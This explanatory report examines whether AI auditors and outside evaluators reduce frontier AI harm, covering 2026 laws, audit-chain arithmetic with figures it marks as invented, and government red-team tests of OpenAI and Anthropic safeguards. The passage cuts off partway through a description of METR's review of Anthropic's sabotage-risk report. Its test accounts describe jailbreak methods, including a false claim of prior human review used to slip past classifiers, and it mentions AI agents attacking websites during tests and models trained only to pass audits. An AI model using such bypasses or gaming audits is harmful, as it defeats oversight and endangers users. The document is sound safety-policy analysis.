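# Evaluating the promised safety benefits of AI auditors and other intermediaries

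## What are auditors and other intermediaries expected to do for AI safety?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies, called developers, train them. Developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders can't see, including how well the safeguards work and what went wrong in testing. A hospital that wants to use a model, or an insurer pricing the risk of its failures, can take the developer's word or rely on an intermediary that has examined this information. An intermediary stands between a developer and those who rely on or regulate it, and it checks, certifies, insures or blocks.

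In 2026 lawmakers and companies began to rely seriously on intermediaries. Illinois required yearly audits of the largest developers, California began to organise a profession of AI auditors, and six technology companies promised President Trump that they would bring in outside auditors. They acted with urgency partly because of a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked the websites of businesses and governments during tests of their hacking ability. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI. These governments and companies expect outside checks to make harm less likely, but almost nobody has yet measured whether they do.

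### The kinds of intermediary

An auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard, which may be a statute, an industry norm or the developer's own safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for such work. Under it, auditors would examine the whole company: its models, its computing hardware, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. Illinois will require a narrower audit of this general type from 2028.

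An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network without help. An audit may include such tests, but it also covers matters that no test of a model can reach, such as which employees are able to copy the model. Some evaluators would work inside the developer's offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*

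A certifier gives a verdict that other people can use without reading the evidence behind it. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from any model that fell short of their requirements.

Insurers agree to pay part of the cost of a harm in return for a premium. They lose money if they misjudge the risk, and they can ask for an audit before offering a policy. The AI Underwriting Company, which sells cover for AI agents, is an early example. The market is unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to respond, one way or the other, to insurers that have asked about excluding AI risks from their policies.

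Any of these bodies becomes a gatekeeper if its refusal can stop a release, a sale or an insurance policy. Most AI auditors in the United States can only report their findings. But Vietnam's AI law, according to the law firm Cooley, requires high-risk systems to go through conformity assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment. Public purchasing could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a health ministry bought only audited models, as Brundage and colleagues would like, a developer would lose the contract after an unfavourable audit.

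Unlike outside intermediaries, a developer's own safety team works for the management whose product it is testing, though it usually has the best access and often the most expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says only that, compared with internal review, outsiders "could" reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise.

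Government inspectors answer to the state, and a legislature can give them the power to compel companies to cooperate, but they do not always have it. Hatheway (2026) pointed out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models in the United States, works through voluntary agreements with developers. An outside auditor backed by a statute may therefore get more access to a company than a government tester without one.

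### The promised benefits

Most obviously, outsiders are expected to find faults before a model reaches the public. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, told a gathering of United Nations officials that evaluation would lead companies to make safe products and keep them from releasing systems that could wreak havoc with banking and infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues are more specific, saying that outsiders need a way to verify whether the safeguards a company has promised exist.

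McNerney also spoke of putting companies "on notice", which promises deterrence. A developer that expects an inspection has a reason to fix weaknesses beforehand, or to avoid cutting corners in the first place. Audit reports don't show the problems prevented this way, so a very effective audit regime might report few faults, and anyone who judged it by that number would underrate it.

Auditors are also supposed to carry lessons from one company to another. A developer sees little of its competitors' near misses, whereas an auditor with several clients can see the same mistake recur. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing to create a system for learning from real-world outcomes and updating standards accordingly. Their secrecy rules are in some tension with this, because companies could confine the most sensitive information to part of the audit team, on site and under strict nondisclosure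 agreements. Auditors would presumably have to share most lessons in general form, through revised standards.

Auditors and other intermediaries are also expected to help people who must make decisions about AI but cannot inspect it themselves. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may entrench policies that do not work if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait. Verified information about companies would make that choice easier, and would also help insurers set premiums and customers choose products. Brundage and colleagues list more confident investment and deployment as a benefit, especially in high-stakes sectors. More deployment improves safety only if the auditor's favourable verdict is correct.

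Beyond these intermediate benefits, some advocates promise less harm. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues write that such auditing, "if well-executed and scaled", would improve safety and security outcomes for users and other affected people. In a September blog post quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive, OpenAI similarly claimed that California could help establish a national system of independent assessment that "produces better safety outcomes". Both statements are forecasts about a system that does not yet exist. Several of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would carry out the audits or insure the companies, which gives them useful experience but also an interest in the answer.

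Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much trust an audit's conclusion deserves. They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

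At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, which would mean that today's audits cannot rule out serious deception by the developer.

The scale measures confidence in an audit's findings, not safety. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company follows its safety policy exactly, even if the policy is poor.

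### Laws and pledges in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, Illinois was the only American state with a law requiring frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Of the other measures, the auditor register organises the supply of auditors (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*), the federal bill proposes a duty (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and the White House agreement records a promise (National Law Review).

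| Measure | Who undergoes the audit | Who carries it out | From when | Consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to | Independent verification organisations with a state designation | State agency must act by 1 January 2028 | Yearly reports by these organisations to the agency and the Legislature | CalMatters |
| California AB 1405 | Developers that choose to | Auditors on a state register | Governor ordered a faster timetable in September 2026 | Nobody outside the register may offer or conduct an AI audit | Transparency Coalition |
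| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million | An independent third party that the developer hires | 1 January 2028 | Public summary and redacted report; report to two state authorities | Cooley |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest frontier developers | Independent auditors | Not in force | None unless Congress passes it | Broadband Breakfast |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signature on 29 September 2026 | Reports to a board committee; no penalty | National Law Review |
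| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Third-party evaluators inside the company | Pledges of September 2026 | None in law | ANI |

California has so far focused on the supply of AI auditors. SB 813 instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and to set up the selection and regulation of independent verification organisations, bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It does not require developers to hire one. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement in response to opposition.

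SB 813 also lost its most contentious provision before it was enacted. Under the early draft, if a developer was sued over injury or property damage and its model was certified at the time, the court would have applied a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff would have had to disprove. The legislative digest of the enacted law contains no such protection. Without it, developers lose a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but a mistaken certificate also cannot weaken a victim's case in that way.

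Nine days after signing the two bills, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered his officials to implement them faster and to convene experts on what should follow. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the experts were to consider, among other things, whether to require developers to embed a verification organisation on site. The resulting recommendations, which the state released on 18 November, go much further than the September laws. The main ones, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are that the state would set baseline standards, developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

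Under two further recommendations reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, who now choose their own. It could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or expertise. Auditors would also have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relayed a report by the Anadolu news agency. If all this became law, private organisations would test the models and the state would keep the power to halt them.

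None of this is binding yet. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The Illinois law is firmer. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Every year the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Cooley warns its clients that the findings may become evidence in enforcement actions or litigation, which gives the audit some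 force, but the firm describes no power for the auditor to delay a release. The yearly schedule is also a weakness. Brundage and colleagues observe that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, whose requirements vary with the size of the developer. OpenAI endorsed its audit provisions in September, the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill is disputed because, as introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas that include third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan released an outline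 that would preserve more protective state laws, but she did not release the full text. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first or a member reintroduces it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that the states may move faster than Congress.

The White House accord has four layers of safeguards: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether the public will see the results.

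Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may fill some of these gaps themselves. They plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set qualifications for auditors and could open by early 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which cited The Information. If California also adopts licensing, the state and the companies being audited could end up with different lists of acceptable auditors.

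### Why finding faults is not the same as reducing harm

All these measures specify activities, such as an audit, a report or a committee meeting. The public wants them to produce a better safety outcome, meaning less harm. Writing reports and finding faults may lead to less harm, but they are not safety outcomes themselves.

Suppose an auditor finds that the software meant to stop AI agents from leaving their test environment does not cover one group of servers. The developer closes the gap within a week, and the audit report lists it as a serious fault that has been fixed. The fix alone does not show that the audit made the world safer.

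When an auditor finds a security gap in a developer's servers and engineers close it, the audit may have prevented serious harm, such as an AI agent getting through the gap and breaking into a hospital's network. But the developer's own security team might have been about to check those servers anyway, or no agent might ever have run on them. The engineers might also have put off a more urgent repair to close the gap. The audit report would be the same in all these cases, so readers can't tell from it what would have happened without the auditor.

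Direct evidence that an intermediary works would compare safety outcomes with and without it, such as the number of serious incidents at audited developers and at similar unaudited ones. The finding about the servers is indirect evidence. It supports part of a mechanism, the chain of steps by which an audit is supposed to reduce harm, because it shows that this auditor could find a real fault. It doesn't show whether the remaining steps hold.

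In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, a state is considering compulsory yearly audits of five developers. Without audits, each developer has a 10% chance a year of a serious incident. The audits would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million per developer.

Without audits, the state should expect 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 serious incidents a year, or one every two years on average. If the developers' incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41%. If audits reduce each developer's risk by a proportion *r*, they prevent 0.5 × *r* incidents a year. If *r* is 20%, each developer's risk falls from 10% to 8%, and the state avoids one incident every ten years on average, at a cost of $500 million per incident avoided. If *r* is zero, the state still spends $50 million a year but prevents no incidents, even if the audit reports are thorough.

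The laws and pledges specify who carries out an audit and who reads it, and the assurance levels rate how much to trust it, but none of them gives a value for *r*. The first year's record wouldn't reveal much either, because a year with no serious incident is more likely than not whether or not the audits reduce the risk. In this invented case, the chance of such a year is 59% without audits and 66% with audits that cut the risk by a fifth.

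## What must be true for an audit to reduce harm?

Audits lower the chance of a serious incident by some proportion *r*, and the size of *r* depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. The auditor has to find a fault and tell somebody about it, and that person has to respond effectively.

Accounting researchers began to analyse this series decades ago. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of a financial audit as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field.

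DeAngelo could stop at the report because investors can protect themselves once they know that a company's accounts are wrong, for instance by selling its shares. People whom a frontier AI model might harm usually have no such way out, so somebody has to repair the fault or keep the model out of use. An AI auditor may also examine only a small part of a company, and may never look where the danger is. An audit therefore prevents an incident only if five things happen:

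1. Scope: the dangerous fault lies within what the auditor examines.
2. Detection: the auditor finds it.
3. Reporting: the auditor reports it to someone who could act.
4. Action: the developer or an authority acts on the report.
5. Repair: the action removes the danger.

The market's estimate drops out of this longer version. Harm depends on what the auditor would really find and report, whatever investors believe.

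### Where the chain can break

A careful audit can miss a harm if it examines the wrong thing. Until 2019 NIST, the American standards institute, did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition software. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that NIST overlooked for years that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. They add that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents attacked outside websites during tests, so an audit of only the products that customers use could easily have missed the weakness.

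Auditors need access as well as skill to detect problems. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose auditors missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Auditors of AI models have a further difficulty because most of their tests are behavioural, meaning that they give the model a task and watch what it does. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), such tests can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present. A model that fails to break into a network may lack the skill, or the auditor may have set the task badly.

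DeAngelo's theory was largely about why an auditor might find a breach and not report it. As Simunic and Stein (1986) summarize it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, auditors' costs fall as they learn a client's business over the years, so an established client becomes profitable to keep and gains some power over them. But an auditor who hides a breach for one client risks losing all the others if the truth comes out, so a firm with many clients should be harder to corrupt. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning effect in auditing, and they found the connection between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague.

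If DeAngelo was right, the outlook for auditing frontier AI is poor, because there are few leading developers and an auditor may depend on two or three of them for most of its income. Apollo Research, which audits AI models, worries that such auditors would become "sycophantic". A developer can also control what happens to a finding. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates, commissioned an audit, set its scope, handled the public communication of the results and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading them.

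Someone must then act on the audit's findings. Apollo Research observed in 2023 that auditors of frontier models could make only non-binding recommendations, and it saw little point in audits that do not lead to interventions. Evidence from finance suggests that non-binding reports may still have some effect. *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) analysed misstatements behind enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1982 and 2012. The misconduct was more likely to end just after a company published audited accounts or announced a change of auditor, particularly if the audit report contained explanatory language. This is consistent with auditors' reports prompting action, but other things companies do when they close their books for the year could also explain the timing,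 and the sample excludes misconduct that never led to enforcement.

The repair may also fail. Apollo Research admits that auditors can often tell that a model is unsafe without knowing how to make it safe. A developer might respond by training the model until it passes the auditor's test, which could leave the underlying tendency in place and make it harder to detect. Keeping the model off the market is a more reliable remedy, but it doesn't protect anyone from a model that is dangerous even inside the company. A repair can also stop working as engineers change the software around the model.

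### The arithmetic of the chain

Assume, to keep the sums simple, that every serious incident starts from a single dangerous fault. Then *r* is the product of five probabilities:

*r* = P(scope) × P(detection | scope) × P(reporting | scope, detection) × P(action | scope, detection, reporting) × P(repair | all four)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(detection | scope) is the chance that the auditor finds a dangerous fault given that the fault lies within the audit's scope. Organisers can estimate this detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the auditor catches.

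In the invented case of the five developers, whose audits cost $50 million a year, suppose the five links have the values 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, which are also invented. Their product is only 0.134, even though none is below 0.5, so the audits lower each developer's yearly risk from 10% to about 8.7%. Across the five developers, the audits prevent 0.067 incidents a year, or about one every 15 years.

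The table shows what happens to this invented case when some of the values change.

| Change | *r* | Yearly risk per developer | Cost per incident avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 | 8.7% | $744 million |
| Detection rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.269 | 7.3% | $372 million |
| Action rises from 0.7 to 1 | 0.192 | 8.1% | $521 million |
| Every link rises by 0.1 | 0.272 | 7.3% | $367 million |
| Action falls from 0.7 to 0.1 | 0.019 | 9.8% | $5.2 billion |
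| Any link falls to 0 | 0 | 10% | No incident avoided |

Even an auditor who caught every fault within the scope would leave almost three quarters of the risk in place. Raising all five links by 0.1 would reduce risk slightly more than perfecting detection. A small improvement of fixed size helps most at the weakest link, because the gain in *r* equals the improvement multiplied by the values of the other four. A state with excellent auditors but no power to make developers act would therefore gain more from that power than from better auditors.

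The values must be conditional for their product to be correct. Suppose a researcher measures detection as a share of all dangerous faults, including those outside the audit's scope, and gets 0.3. Multiplying this by 0.6 for scope would count the scope limits twice and give an *r* of 0.081 instead of 0.134.

The opposite error is probably more common. A developer's records might show that it acts on 70% of the faults that auditors report. But developers presumably act most readily on faults that are easy to fix, and fixing a dangerous one may require postponing a launch. If the developer acts on only 30% of the dangerous faults, *r* falls to 0.058 and the yearly risk is 9.4%.

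These conditions can also fail together. Managers who hide documents from the auditor will probably also dispute the findings and delay repairs. The audits might then do most of their good at the companies that needed them least, and averages over five developers would conceal this pattern.

The calculation must exclude faults that the developer would have fixed before they did harm. These faults never lead to an incident, so the 10% risk without audits does not include them. For example, an audit's scope might cover 100 dangerous faults, of which the auditor finds 50, for an apparent detection rate of 0.5. The developer's own team would have fixed 40 of the 100 in time, and the auditor's 50 include 35 of these because most were easy to spot. The auditor therefore found 15 of the 60 faults that the team would not have fixed in time. The detection rate used in the chain should be 0.25, which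 halves *r* to 0.067. The auditor still deserves credit for finding a fault that the team would have fixed too late.

Accounting researchers have struggled with the same problem. *What exactly do we mean by audit quality?* (2023) argues for judging audits by their outcomes, meaning the auditor's report and the quality of the audited accounts. But those outcomes also depend on the company's own characteristics and reporting systems, as DeFond and Zhang (2014) note in *A review of archival auditing research*. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, conclude that audit opinions in the United States are extraordinarily accurate, although the regulator found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. Both can be true if most companies keep honest books, because an auditor who approved all accounts without reading them would then usually be right.

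No one has measured the five values for frontier AI audits, so any calculated *r* is only as credible as the guesses used to produce it.

### Different audits at different points

A state doesn't have to rely on a single kind of audit. Apollo Research traces the effects of an AI system back to their causes and describes five kinds, each aimed at a different stretch of the path. Suppose that a developer plans a model that might learn to break into computer networks:

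- In a training design audit, the auditor looks at the data, the computing power and the plan for the training run, so that the developer can avoid creating the dangerous ability at all.
- In an AI system evaluation, the auditor tests whether the model has acquired it.
- A deployment audit covers who may use the model and what it can reach, such as the internet or particular software tools.
- A security audit covers the ways in which it could get out of its test environment, or in which a thief could copy it.
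- In a governance audit, the auditor examines the institutions themselves, for instance whether a manager who receives a warning is able to stop the release.

Each type of audit can prevent harm, but they have different weak points. A governance auditor won't discover that a model can hack, but a good one could make managers more likely to act when an evaluator discovers it. An evaluation after training comes too late if the model escapes during training, so Apollo Research lists a safe development environment among its theory's assumptions.

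Apollo Research also recommends several independent audits as "defence in depth", using methods whose failures are as uncorrelated as possible. In the invented case, suppose a second auditor examines the same area and also has a detection rate of 0.5. If the two miss faults independently, together they find 0.75 of the faults, and the yearly risk falls to 8.0% instead of 8.7%. If they run the same tests and miss the same faults, the second audit adds cost without reducing the risk further.

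Some of the expected benefits of audits do not involve repairing a particular fault. Repeated evaluations would let researchers see which methods of making models behave as intended work, before a failure does damage outside the laboratory. A vivid demonstration of a dangerous ability might persuade lawmakers to regulate every developer. A delayed release gives safety researchers more time. These effects could be larger than anything in the five-link chain, but they are harder to trace to any one audit.

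### Deterrence

An audit may also prevent faults from arising. Apollo Research suggests that a laboratory will be more cautious if it expects an audit and would pay a financial or reputational price for failing it. The usual way to express this is that a developer takes more care when

*q* × *F* > *S*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *S* is the amount that the developer saves by cutting the corner. The relevant *q* is the developer's own estimate, because it has to decide before it knows what the auditor will find.

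A small decline in the quality of audits can remove the deterrent against skipping safety work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can save $4 million by skipping a round of security tests but would lose $20 million in fines and contracts if exposed. In the invented chain, the auditor looks in the right place, finds the fault and reports it with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. The expected penalty is $4.8 million, so the developer runs the tests. If the detection rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected penalty would be $3.84 million and the developer would skip them.

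The lack of a penalty can also weaken an audit's deterrent effect. The White House accord carries no legal penalty, so the main deterrents are the board's displeasure and harm to the company's reputation. Fear of an auditor also can't directly prevent a fault that the developer doesn't know about, although it may persuade the developer to search harder for faults.

Raji and colleagues cite two findings from other fields that fit the theory. People pay their taxes far more faithfully when banks and employers report their income to the authorities than when they report it themselves. And a study of 205 hospitals in England found that patients rated them cleaner during periods when inspections took place. But the hospital result also suggests that some of the extra care lasted only as long as the inspectors were around. A developer that knows the date of its yearly audit could likewise take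 extra care only around that date.

Raising the penalty could make the auditor's work harder. The Heritage Foundation, discussing criminal penalties for financial fraud, warns that severe penalties lead honest people to distort what they disclose if courts sometimes punish the wrong person. An engineer at an AI company might respond to such penalties by putting fewer doubts in writing.

Deterrence adds to the effect of the chain. In the invented case, if deterrence lowered each developer's yearly risk from 10% to 8% and the auditors then removed 13.4% of the remaining risk, the yearly risk would fall to 6.9%.

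A clean audit record is very hard to interpret. The developer may have been careful because it expected the audit, it may have been careful anyway, or the auditor may have missed a fault. Simunic and Stein compare an auditor's credibility to the power of a statistical test, meaning its chance of detecting an error that exists, and they expect readers to revise their beliefs accordingly. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a dangerous fault. If the auditor would expose such a fault 24% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean report should lower the outsider's estimate only to 43%. If the auditor would expose it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to 9%. A reader who took the first auditor's clean report as proof of safety would have false assurance, meaning unwarranted confidence created by a favourable audit.

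### Who can stop a careless developer?

Where penalties do not deter, the law can turn to third parties. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts. He set out four conditions for making somebody a gatekeeper by law, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

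1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives for gatekeeping are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent third parties. Frontier AI plausibly meets the condition about penalties, because an incident could do more damage than a developer could pay for. Whether the other conditions are met depends on who the gatekeeper is.

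An AI auditor is well placed to detect misconduct but has little power to prevent it. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who refuse to deal with wrongdoers, from "whistleblowers", who alert the authorities, and "chaperones", who influence a client through a long relationship. The auditors in Illinois are closest to whistleblowers, and embedded evaluators would be something like chaperones. Neither can block a model's release. A developer that chooses its own auditor can also go to a different one, an option California would remove if it assigned auditors to developers.

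It is uncertain whether the law could make auditors try hard enough. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in only 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17%. They caution that this may be the right level, since auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case. Still, an auditor could reasonably infer that signing false accounts seldom leads to charges. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira propose that enforcers treat a company leniently for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency.

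An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it already has a private incentive to be careful, and there is less need for the law to create one. But the incentive ends at the policy's limit. An insurer that has promised to pay at most $100 million loses no more from a $10 billion catastrophe than from a $100 million accident. Refusing to insure a developer also won't stop it unless it needs the policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy only from frontier companies with explicit cover for AI risks. This would give insurers some power to block public contracts, but a rich developer could still sell to everyone else without insurance.

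Cloud providers, which rent out the computers on which many models train and run, can stop a developer most directly. But a developer that owned its data centres would not depend on them, and one that rented could look for another provider. Cloud providers may also have little motive to intervene. Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, but a cloud provider earns more when a developer trains and sells more, and some of the largest providers own shares in developers.

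Cloud providers are also poor detectors, because they can see how much computing a customer uses but not whether the customer's safeguards work. Regulators could require them to check. In other industries, according to Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers*, firms must reserve the right in their contracts to inspect their business partners, and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. The article warns that a badly designed system of this kind would give firms a great deal of unaccountable authority. Punishment could also do serious harm to innocent third parties. A provider that shut down a developer's servers would cut off every hospital and business that relied on the developer's models.

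Auditors can detect dangerous models and cloud providers can block them, but neither can do both. A legislature could combine these abilities by forbidding providers to host a frontier model without a favourable audit. Providers would then need no expertise in AI safety, but they would also have no way of noticing a bad audit, so they would not stop a dangerous model that had wrongly passed.

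## What do AI audits and outside tests show so far?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study comparing safety outcomes at frontier developers with and without an audit or outside test. So there is no direct evidence yet on whether intermediaries make frontier AI safer.

The indirect evidence is better. Government testers have found serious faults that developers then fixed, and a nonprofit evaluator got a developer to correct its account of its risks. Audits of hiring tools, face-analysis software and online platforms also provide evidence about steps in the audit process, from setting the scope to fixing faults, that the frontier cases barely cover.

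Most public information about frontier models comes from their developers or from testers who needed the developers' permission. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The public is therefore more likely to hear about faults that developers fixed quickly than about faults they left unfixed.

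### Government tests of safeguards

The most detailed accounts of faults and fixes are about the work of two government testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI and Anthropic both described that work in announcements on 12 September 2025.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf, and found two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could in some circumstances have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. Then it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half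 the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

In this case CAISI found a dangerous fault, and OpenAI heard about it immediately and acted. OpenAI's own team could plausibly have missed the fault for some time, because the attack required expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI. But CAISI tested a product that OpenAI had already released, so the test did not protect the first users. OpenAI also does not describe a second test by CAISI to confirm that the fix worked.

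UK AISI did test OpenAI's repairs. Starting in May 2025, it attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons or cause similar harm. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again.

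UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports to OpenAI, which responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the software that detects forbidden content. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, UK AISI could still find "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. But developing them required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

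This before-and-after comparison supports the repair link as well as the earlier ones, but it does not isolate UK AISI's contribution, because OpenAI was running other internal and external tests of the same safeguards, including campaigns of more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI also points out that real attackers would not have had the testers' generous access, and that some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. Some of the extra faults that deep access reveals might therefore never have led to an incident.

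Anthropic's experience was similar. CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. After another attack, it restructured the safeguards to address a class of weaknesses, which is more impressive than a patch because it might also stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The testers found some of the vulnerabilities only after Anthropic had deployed the models, so testing before release had not been enough.

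Both accounts come from companies describing their own successes. A 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was less flattering. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. The public could already use the model. The test had exposed the weakness, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the updates had removed the danger.

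UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures progress by comparing two models released six months apart. It finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. This is a surrogate measure, something measurable now that stands in for a later safety outcome. It is a sensible one because safeguards that are harder to break should stop more attackers. But without a comparison between tested and untested models, it can't show how much of the difference is due to outside testing. UK AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

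### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. In 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's main task was to check whether Anthropic's evidence supported this conclusion.

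Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, a critique by its internal stress-testing team, and written answers to a list of assumptions that METR wanted it to confirm. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

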